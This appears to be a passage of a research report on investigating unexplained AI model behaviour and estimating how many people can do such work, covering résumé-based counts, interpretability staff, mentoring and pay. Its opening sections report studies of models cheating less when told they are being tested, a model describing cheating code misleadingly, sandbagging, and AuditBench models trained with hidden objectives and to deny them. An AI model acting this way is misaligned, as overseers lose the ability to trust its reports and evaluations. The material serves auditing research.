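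Outsiders can run a rougher version by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice warns that it is tentative, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

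In a separate experiment, the same team ran Fable 5.2 on the team's own unfinished benchmark, which covers a range of tasks. The grading software marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model described them so reassuringly that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. In fact, the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference changed what the solution did. Checking a model's statement against its code, logs or tool calls takes more work than reading the statement, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

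### Investigations where someone knows the answer

These checks help to judge a single explanation. Judging a method or a team of investigators requires many cases with a known answer. Researchers create these cases by planting a behaviour in a model, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit its scoring system, then to conceal that objective from anyone who questioned it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its makers had done, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. This is encouraging, since the model had been trained to conceal it, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse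 on a test than it could. Investigators who could only send text to the models and read the replies failed to identify the sandbagging models.

Such exercises are hard to repeat, because they need experts, and no expert can take part again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the experts with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues took Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One behaviour is secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations in which an assistant showed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit its behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

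The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
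| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without examining the target model's internals. One of them, asking the target to write the user's side of the conversation, worked well on the model that flattered Anthropic's staff, because that model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model. No tool for examining activations had helped on that version.

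Features from a sparse autoencoder helped in some cases but made little difference on most targets. On one version, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the autoencoder. The improvement came from features about regulation and criticism of government, which the agent used to decide what to ask about. With each of two text-based tools, the agent found the bias in 15 runs.

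The agent often failed even when a tool gave it the right evidence. In a model trained to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool hindered the investigation by making models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time on. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator makes of it the "tool-to-agent gap". They say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, in which case some of the low scores would reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 as well as those of the tools.

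The scoring was also generous, because a successful run could include nine wrong guesses out of ten, and in a real case nobody would be there to say which guess was right. Every target had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

The results apply to real incidents only to the extent that planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find, because they added each one in a short, separate round of training, which earlier research found changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that developed over a long training process may be spread more widely. Success also varied greatly with how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models,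 which had learned from documents. They succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Nobody knows which of these groups is closest to a commercial model that misbehaves. A better test would use behaviours that developers found by accident and later traced to a confirmed cause. Very few such cases exist so far, and even the case of OpenAI's goblins lacks the final experiment that would confirm where they came from.

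## How many people can do this work

Anyone who can delete a line from a system prompt and count refund promises can test the shop supplier's explanation. Tracing the goblins to a scoring rule required OpenAI staff who had the training records and knew how to compare them. Finding the "toxic persona" required OpenAI researchers who could train a second network on the model's activations. These are different groups, and estimates of their sizes rest on very different evidence.

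| Skill | Estimate | Date | Method | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building products on existing models | Thousands at one large firm (3,500 résumé matches at Accenture) | August 2025 | Word search on LinkedIn | Résumés list skills that people barely use and omit others that they have |
| Training or adapting models | About 1,100 people at 403 firms | August 2025 | Keyword searches and AI ratings of résumés, combined statistically | The result depends on an assumed share of experts, and it leaves out people who only adapt models |
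| Training a frontier model | From under 150 to under 1,000 people | December 2024 and August 2025 | Two executives' judgements in interviews | Nobody made a list or set a threshold |
| Studying model internals | 122 FTE (full-time equivalents) | September 2025 | Staff numbers estimated from organisations' websites | Each organisation has only one label, and most academics are missing |

All four estimates are more than a year old. None comes from giving people a misbehaving model and seeing who can explain it.

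### Four counts of one company

People who build products on models write system prompts, connect a model to a firm's documents and tools, and check its output. If they know some statistics, they can carry out the early steps of an investigation. Their number depends on whether the count includes people who don't do this work as a profession, such as a shop manager who once wrote a system prompt.

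Counts based on résumés depend heavily on where the line is drawn. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-learning researchers inside IT consultancies, the firms that build and run software for other companies. One of the largest, Accenture, had about 550,000 staff on LinkedIn. Each of the searches below also required a term such as "machine learning" or "deep learning".

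| What the researchers counted at Accenture | People |
|---|---|
| Résumés with a word that is common among experts, such as "research scientist" or "candidate" | 3,500 |
| Résumés without words that are rare among experts, such as "certificate" or "customer" | 3,400 |
| Résumés that met both conditions | 186 |
| Final estimate of people with research skill | 76 (80% interval 13 to 280) |

Accenture has thousands of people with machine learning on their résumés, but fewer than a hundred machine-learning researchers. The larger figure is closer to the number who might build on models, though it leaves out people who do so but don't use the expected terms on their résumés.

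### The estimate of 1,121 researchers

Schons and colleagues wanted people who could train a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. They should also be able to turn a written method into working code, understand research papers and explain their progress clearly. The definition also includes finding the root cause when a model behaves unexpectedly, a skill directly relevant to this report.

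The team screened 2,121 organisations in the summer of 2025 and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. Together these firms had 3.27 million employees. Two people read 585 résumés and judged that 153 belonged to experts. The team used these judgements to measure the accuracy of three keyword filters and three AI models, then combined all six into one estimate. It ran the AI models on about 250,000 profiles. For the largest firms and some others, the team had only keyword-search totals, so it generated artificial individual records to match them.

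The combined method recognised 79% of the experts and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. That is good for a résumé filter, but 7.4% of 3.27 million is about 240,000 people. The team therefore had to assume in advance how common experts are in firms of each size, and then update that assumption with what the filters found. In simplified form:

odds after acceptance = odds before × 0.79 / 0.074 ≈ odds before × 10.7

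| Employees in the firm | Assumed share of experts | Chance that an accepted person is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The same résumé therefore counts as about half a person at a small firm and a hundredth of a person at a giant one. The actual model also accounts for which of the six filters accepted someone and treats the assumed shares as uncertain, but the weight it gives a résumé still depends on the employer in the same way.

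The median estimate for all 403 firms was 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The team detected nobody in 126 firms. It was fairly confident that another 81 had at least one expert, and those 81 accounted for 890 of the total. Experts made up a much larger share of staff at specialised firms than at large ones. Modulai, a Swedish firm with 27 employees, had an estimated five experts, while the 20 largest firms had about 401 among more than three million staff. Those 20 firms supply more than a third of the total, but they are also the firms the team knew least about, and their estimate has an interval from 57 to 1,474.

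Not all of these people are available for other work, either. The 403 "consultancies" include Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop their own language models, and the Russian search company Yandex. These three account for about 132 of the 1,121.

### Why the method finds nine researchers at Anthropic

As a check, the team also ran its method on well-known AI companies. The method estimated that nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees had the skill, with an interval of 1 to 26. Anthropic's published interpretability research alone would need more people than that. The estimate for Thinking Machines Lab was zero, although its engineers explained why models give different answers at temperature zero.

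Schons and colleagues call the Anthropic figure of nine implausible because they had no AI ratings for the company's résumés and had set their assumptions for consultancies. The arithmetic supports them. The method assumes that 1% of staff at a firm of this size are experts, which gives 20 people. The team also halved every estimate based on artificial records, because such estimates had come out too high elsewhere. Half of 20 is ten, so the figure of nine comes almost entirely from the 1% assumption rather than from the résumés.

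Where AI ratings were available, they did not solve the problem. The three AI models accepted between 397 and 845 people at OpenAI and between 1,285 and 1,803 at Google DeepMind, but the final estimates were 96 for OpenAI and 237 for Google DeepMind because the method still assumed that experts were rare at these companies.

The consultancy estimate is probably less wrong, because the team chose its assumptions with consultancies in mind. Still, this error means that 1,121 should be read as "probably somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand". The method isn't suited to comparing consultancies with the companies that train frontier models.

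The instructions given to the AI models also don't fully match the definition. The models were instructed to judge whether a person could design a complex model architecture, and to reject people who mainly fine-tune existing models, run them in production or program the hardware. They might well reject an engineer who could trace a compiler bug like the one that degraded Claude in August 2025. They would probably accept someone who had designed a new architecture for a doctoral thesis, even if that person had never investigated a fault in a running system.

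### What eight firms did in three days

A résumé is weak evidence of skill, so the team offered some firms a trial. It approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside its list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each firm had three days and the equivalent of two full-time people to implement an "unlearning" method in an existing research codebase. Unlearning trains a model to lose selected knowledge. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results, giving the most weight to technical correctness.

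Three firms scored above 90%. Two more received a conditional recommendation, and three scored below the 50% needed for one. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, apart from two firms that worked for free. Coding agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same task eight times each and scored between 30 and 40%. Most attempts produced reasonable code, but few ran the unlearning to completion. This comparison is out of date because both models are from mid-2025 and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

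The trial is the only part of this evidence that comes from watching people do the work. It shows that a few consultancies can do difficult research tasks to a high standard. It can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,121 could do the same, because the eight firms had volunteered and been selected through an application and an interview.

The task also differed from an investigation, because the firms received a method and had to make it work, while an investigator has to decide what to test. Schons and colleagues found that even very competent consultancies preferred to have an outside senior researcher set the direction. Such firms could rerun a prompt thousands of times or retrain a model without a particular dataset if someone else had worked out which prompt or dataset to suspect.

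### The few hundred who can train a frontier model

In two interviews with The Verge, a technology news site, the interviewer suggested that "fewer than 1,000" people can build a frontier model, and the guest agreed.

In The Verge's December 2024 interview *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, the interviewer suggests to Naveen Rao that fewer than 1,000 researchers could create such a model. Rao, vice president of AI at the software company Databricks, was closely involved in recruiting researchers. He answers "Yeah" and adds that this is why companies compete so hard for them. He compares finding top researchers to finding the basketball player LeBron James. The Blaze attributes a smaller figure to him, "only a couple hundred people in the world". The two figures are compatible, since a couple of hundred is also under 1,000, but anyone planning around them would want to know which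 he meant.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, from August 2025, Heath asked David Luan how many people could conceive and build a frontier model as a whole. Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab at the time, had earlier led research and engineering teams at OpenAI and the training of a large language model at Google. He said he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a very large amount of computing power. He added that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150. These figures add up to about 650, and Luan agreed with Heath that the total was probably under 1,000.

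Also in August, Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman thought the number of people capable of making discoveries on the way to superintelligence was "much bigger than people think". He guessed that there were many thousands, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands. He said some companies had decided to "go after a few shiny names".

All three men recruit researchers, and none described a method for reaching his guess. Their guesses suit their positions, since enormous pay for each researcher looks reasonable if only 150 people can do the job, while a rival that offers such pay looks foolish if 100,000 can.

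They were also answering different questions. Luan counted people he would trust with an expensive training run now, in practice those who have already worked on one. Altman was talking about people who could do such work if a company found them. Luan agrees that newcomers learn fast, and says some of the best people in the field started only three or four years earlier. A company that has to explain an incident this month can draw only on people who already have the experience. A government planning over five years could reasonably consider the larger group, although Altman's figure is too vague to plan with.

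Experience with frontier training matters more for some investigations than for others. Luan points out that every decision in training a large model interferes with every other, often unpredictably, because they all end up in the same set of weights. OpenAI met this problem when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Someone who has seen many such interactions would probably suspect the scoring rules sooner than a good researcher who had only trained small models would. But people with this experience work for competing companies, and each can examine only their own employer's training records.

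### 122 people who study model internals

Looking inside a model, known as interpretability, requires yet another skill. In September 2025, a list of organisations doing technical AI safety research, compiled from web searches and staff pages, contained 70 organisations with 645 full-time-equivalent staff. Each organisation had one label for its main field, and for ten of them it was "interpretability".

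| Organisation | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| **Total** | **122** |

These ten make up 19% of the 645. Some faults in the count inflate that total, and others lower it.

Giving each company a single label causes the most obvious errors. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, although the company's safety staff also work on other problems. OpenAI's 15 are labelled "LLM safety" and Google DeepMind's 30 "miscellaneous", so neither company adds anyone to the 122, although both employ interpretability researchers. If none of Anthropic's 40 belonged in the count, it would fall to 82. If all 45 people at the other two companies did, it would rise to 167.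 If the staff estimates are right, correcting these labels would give a count between those two figures.

These figures may not be accurate. The compiler guessed each organisation's full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) after looking at websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it had about 18 technical FTE, where the list gave ten. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTE in one entry and 40 in the other, and 25 of the 645 FTE belonged to organisations that had already closed. None of these problems directly affects the interpretability total, but they suggest that it is only a rough estimate.

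Academics are the largest omission. Only two university groups appear among the ten, with 17 FTE between them, and critics of the list noted that it left out many Chinese institutes. A professor who studies language models and spends a third of the week on their internals may not call that work AI safety, and such people would not appear on even a carefully compiled list of safety organisations.

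Conference attendance gives a rough check on how large the number could be. More than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of them will have been students or curious researchers from other fields, but many people who do the work will not have attended. A reasonable guess is that in late 2025 a few hundred people worldwide studied model internals as a large part of their job.

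*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that in early 2025 about 0.1% as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable. If there were 122 interpretability researchers, about 122,000 people would have been making AI more capable; if there were 600, the total would be 600,000. These totals are possible only if they include chip designers, data workers and ordinary engineers. Measured against Luan's 650 frontier trainers, 0.1% would be less than one person. The ratio illustrates how tiny the field is, but it shouldn't be used for calculations.

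The number of people available for a particular incident is smaller than any of these totals. If Claude does something strange, 82 of the 122 people in the table would need Anthropic to give them access to the model's internals. All 122 could study an open-weight model, but there may be no company behind that model willing to pay for the investigation.

### How fast the field is growing

The staff list suggests growth of about 21% a year in technical AI safety. At that rate, the 122 would have become about 148 by September 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and the last one was too low. The 2022 version of the same count implied 484 FTE for 2025, but the later version found 620. Some of that difference may come from organisations that the first count missed.

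The number of papers has grown much faster. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports the number submitted to the workshop's three editions.

| | July 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |

That is 5.6 times as many papers in two years, partly because the same people were writing more of them. In 2024, about 6% of submissions came from people who were first author of more than one. By 2026 the share was 19%, and one person was first author of six. The share of papers with a single author rose from 9% to 24%.

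Counting first authors instead of papers roughly corrects for repeated submissions. In 2024, about 134 papers came from people who were first author only once, and the remaining nine came from at most four people, which makes about 138 first authors. In 2026, about 649 papers came from people who were first author once, and the other 152 came from between 25 and 76 people, which makes roughly 700 first authors, about five times as many as in 2024. Repeated submissions therefore explain only a small part of the increase in papers.

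Some of those people may not be able to do the work. Arditi and colleagues, specialists in the subject who chaired the workshop, read hundreds of the abstracts. They write that they often read one three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references included flagrant inventions. They also ran all the submissions through software that detects AI-generated writing, and found that such text had become more common with each edition of the workshop. It was most common in the rejected papers, while more than 90% of the papers selected as spotlights, the workshop's best, had little of it.

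The software detects a style of writing, which doesn't show who did the research. A good researcher whose first language isn't English may have asked a model to write up genuine results. But someone can now give an agent a research question and receive a document that looks like an interpretability paper, so a finished paper is no longer fair evidence that its first author can run the experiments.

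AI safety's share of accepted papers at the three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, also rose over a longer period, from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figures predate that year's NeurIPS. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers over the whole period. An AI model sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is vague.

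Counting papers is also a poor way to estimate how many people can do this work. A paper usually has several authors, and one author may appear on many papers. A student may write one interpretability paper and then take a job in another field, while someone who spends the year explaining incidents inside a company may publish nothing.

The staff list omits people who work outside safety organisations, and the conference figures help to correct for this. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a detectable connection to a known safety organisation or funder. Even allowing for connections that the search missed, most of the authors probably work elsewhere. The number of people who contribute to the subject must therefore be far larger than the staff of safety organisations.

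Nobody knows how many people could find the cause of an unexplained behaviour. Researchers could measure this directly by giving many people the same model with a planted behaviour, as Marks and colleagues did with four teams, and counting how many find it. Existing estimates probably use résumés, job titles and papers because these are easier to collect.

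## Why so few people can do it

People who study or hire AI researchers give several reasons why so few people can do this work. If the main obstacle is companies' control of the models, more people will learn the work once outsiders have access. But if the field lacks experienced teachers, access will mostly help those who already know what to look for.

### What an outsider can practise on

Only OpenAI's staff could trace the goblins to a scoring rule, because only they had the scores and the training outputs. For the same reason, only people in such companies can learn that kind of tracing. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described the engineers who build safety fixes into commercial models. These fixes have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, factual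 accuracy or following instructions. MATS concludes that nobody can study this work outside the frontier companies. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, so someone who wants to learn the work usually has to get hired for something else first.

MATS describes its findings as impressions rather than the results of a quantitative study, but this one is easy to believe because outsiders have no comparable training process to experiment on.

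Access matters less for studying a model's internals. Neel Nanda's guide *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) describes the subject as one people can learn alone with modest computing power. This is plausible for small models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which requires 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. MATS gives its fellows $8,000 a month for computing in 2026. If one such processor costs $2.50 an hour, that pays for about five days a month with the trillion-parameter model, or for four processors running continuously on smaller ones.

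Outsiders cannot investigate a commercial model's training because they lack access. Few people are good at studying even open-weight models, which anyone can download, so lack of access is not the only obstacle. Researchers have written many papers about these models, but the chairs of the 2026 interpretability workshop could not understand many of the abstracts.

### Learning beside someone who can already do it

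Nanda's guide allows a month or less for the basics, followed by practice projects of one to five days. Learning which experiment to run next and when to distrust a result takes longer. MATS's interviewees called this "research taste" and considered it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Schons and colleagues found the same gap in the consultancies they tested, where even the very competent ones wanted a senior researcher to set the direction.

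Beginners seem to learn this judgement mainly by having someone experienced criticise their choices, which limits how many can learn at once. The listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* shows how few people one well-known teacher can take. In 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research problem. About 32 of them went on to five weeks of paid online work, and about eight of those then did 12 weeks of research in Berkeley.

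A simple model shows why this slows growth. Suppose S senior researchers each supervise k people at a time, who need T years before they can supervise others, and a fraction f of them stay in the field:

new seniors per year = S × k × f / T

If 100 seniors each supervise three trainees for three years, and half of the trainees stay in the field, the field gains 50 seniors a year. These numbers are invented, but the relationship doesn't depend on them. If the field admitted another thousand beginners, it would still gain 50 seniors a year unless some of the beginners could learn without a supervisor. If training took half as long, it would gain 100.

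The field also has few senior researchers because it was tiny until recently. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people in a small, fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced "extremely fast", and he credited much of his own success to luck and timing. The interpretability workshop had about five times as many first authors in 2026 as in 2024. Even if every first author from 2024 had returned, about four in five of those in 2026 would have been new to that role.

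The methods also change faster than universities can write courses on them. Sparse autoencoders were a leading hope in 2024, but by 2025 Google DeepMind's team had made fundamental work on them a lower priority. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that year that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are a much older and simpler tool. That summer he also warned applicants, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, that his research interests had changed. A student who began a four-year doctorate on autoencoders in 2024 will finish after part of the field has switched to other methods.

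Such changes in method can also help newcomers, because nobody has long experience with a new method. But they make written material less useful, so newcomers depend more on current practitioners, most of whom have little time to teach. The evidence that a shortage of mentoring limits the number of skilled people is better than the evidence for most of the other causes, because people who hire also report this shortage and the programmes' small intakes are consistent with it. But the evidence still comes largely from interviews by an organisation that presents itself to funders and applicants as the solution.

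### Pay, and moves into the companies

Companies compete hard for researchers who can train frontier models, but systematic figures on what they pay people who investigate models are hard to find. The clearest recent comparison covers other professions. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Ford, 2026) reports that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

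In the months before June 2026, the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left university posts for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also joined Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, went to OpenAI. Ball said he wanted access, because he thinks decisions hidden inside the companies will matter more to AI's future than most people realise. Access is presumably even more attractive to people who want to study model internals, because the companies also have the strongest models.

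Six moves by well-known people can't show how often people move, and none of the six is an engineer. Pay alone also can't explain why few people have a skill. A professor who moves to Anthropic can still do the work, and may do it better there, and high salaries should attract more students over time.

These departures can still reduce the number of capable people if those who leave would have taught others. They can also make it harder for a regulator or customer to get an independent opinion on a company's account of an incident, since that requires someone who neither works for the company nor hopes to. Ford compares this to the revolving door between public agencies and the industries they regulate, but notes that staff at the leading AI companies have so far been surprisingly willing to criticise their employers, and that universities have bad incentives of their own.

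### Degrees and foreign graduates

In January 2025 the White House published the *AI Talent Report*, in which the Council of Economic Advisers examined whether American universities were keeping up with demand. The Council judged 154 of 2,320 fields of study relevant to AI software or hardware, and compared the growth in degrees with the growth in job advertisements.

| AI software, United States, 2015 to 2022 | Average growth per year |
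|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 31.7% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 8.2% |
| Master's degrees | 8.5% |
| Doctorates | 2.9% |

The figure for advertisements looks too high. Growth of 31.7% a year would have multiplied them almost sevenfold in the seven years to 2022. Elsewhere the report gives an increase of 257% between 2015 and 2023, which is a factor of 3.6, or about 17% a year. That is still twice the growth in bachelor's degrees, so the conclusion that demand grew faster still holds, but it is only about growth. The Council warns that the numbers of advertisements and degrees are not directly comparable, and many people in AI trained in another field or have no degree.

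The American supply depends heavily on people from abroad. In 2022 non-citizens received 59% of AI-relevant doctorates, compared with about 20% of doctorates in other subjects and 11% of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees. The report's summary gives the AI doctoral share as "nearly half", but its data put the share above half every year since 2003. Among foreigners with AI doctorates who had left the United States, more than half said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. Of those working in the country, 60% reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of their counterparts elsewhere. The Council still estimated that about as many people with AI doctorates moved to the United States after their degree as left.

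These figures predate a September 2025 presidential proclamation that put a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The Council's report shows how exposed the country is to such a change, but can't show the effect of this one.

The United States already trains many more people who could learn to explain a model than ever do, so the number of degrees is probably not the limit. In 2022, American universities awarded 1,484 doctorates in fields labelled "computer science" and another 205 in "artificial intelligence". If one in ten of those computer scientists had gone into interpretability, they would have outnumbered the 122 full-time equivalents on the September 2025 staff list. A cut in foreign students would still hurt, because the subject's teachers come disproportionately from doctorates earned mostly by non-citizens.

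### Whether this is a shortage

Economists usually say there is a labour shortage when employers want to hire more people at current pay than are able and willing to take the jobs. The evidence is better for AI safety research as a whole than for interpretability alone, and by that definition the wider field doesn't look short of beginners. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed what organisations had published about hiring over roughly three years. In the review, from late April, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to data Zurek had not yet published.

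An acceptance rate of 3% makes entry sound harder than it is, since people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Comparing the number of graduates with the number of new posts is more informative. The growth shown in the September 2025 staff list implies about 135 additional posts in technical AI safety over the following year. Even if the list missed four posts in five, there would be fewer than 700 new ones for at least 2,000 fellows. Some fellows already have jobs, return to their degrees or complete two programmes, and some posts open when people leave, but these factors would have to be very large to close the gap.

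MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Zurek cautions that MATS is unusually prestigious and that its earlier fellows faced less competition from other programmes.

People who hire describe a field with enough applicants but too few experienced staff and posts. MATS's interviewees said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations with money to spend still look for people who need almost no supervision. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but no approval for more staff. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an earlier account by a recruiter at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, also describes "way more good applicants than positions". MATS still introduces its fellowship by calling AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained"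 problems, which is consistent with these accounts if "talent" means people who can already work alone.

Wages and vacancies could help to decide between the explanations, because each implies a different pattern.

| | If too few people have the skill | If posts and supervisors are scarce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior applicants | Few pass a realistic test | Many pass and still find no job | Hundreds apply; recruiters disagree about quality |
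| Junior vacancies | Stay open | Fill quickly | Some posts stay open for months |
| Junior pay | Rises | Stays flat | No good figures |
| Senior pay | Rises | Rises | High offers, but few figures for investigators |
| New money for junior posts | Mostly moves people between employers | Employs capable people who had no job | Nobody has tested it |

Both explanations predict rising pay for senior people, so we can't use the large offers in the news to choose between them. Data on junior pay would be much more informative, but nobody appears to have collected it.

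The evidence on why posts stay vacant is mixed. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and another routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, yet posts stayed open for months. If capable people were scarce, most of those 20 should have failed later tests, and some recruiters did say that candidates with impressive résumés did badly in work trials. But employers may also be too cautious. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and some organisations openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

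Most of these applicants had backgrounds in areas such as policy, law or operations, so their experience is weak evidence about people who can record a model's activations. Zurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Good applicants may be scarcer than the totals suggest, or programmes that spend very little time on each application may overlook them. Zurek had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on material from MATS. This reliance gives the view of MATS's interviewees more weight in the literature than 23 interviews would normally have.

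On balance, the evidence fits a shortage of people who can work without supervision better than a general shortage of people. Vacancies also understate the problem for people affected by unexplained behaviour, because employers advertise only for the investigators they are willing to pay for. Christian Debes thinks most teams record a fault and move on, and a team that does this advertises no job. The supply of investigators could therefore match employers' demand even if most of this behaviour were never explained.

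### Whether AI-written code leaves engineers knowing less

Engineers increasingly have AI models write their code, which may affect how many of them learn to find faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment on this question with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and could read instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

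The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but its chart shows the average without AI nearer 65%. The 4.15-point difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread within a group. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a random AI user would outscore a random non-user about 30% of the time. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 1 of 100 such experiments.

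The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it did not. The largest difference in quiz scores was on debugging, the skill closest to investigating a model. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out their causes.

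They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
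| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no assistant. The other 12 averaged 33%. People who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thinking about the code. But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so the table can't show that asking such questions protects learning.

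The experiment has other limits. It covered one library for about an hour, and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so it didn't measure lasting skill or the ability to find a fault in a real system. Participants were told to work as fast as they could, and none had a job that depended on knowing Trio. Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. GPT-4o in a chat window is far behind today's coding agents, which can complete a task without the engineer reading any code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they didn't test this.

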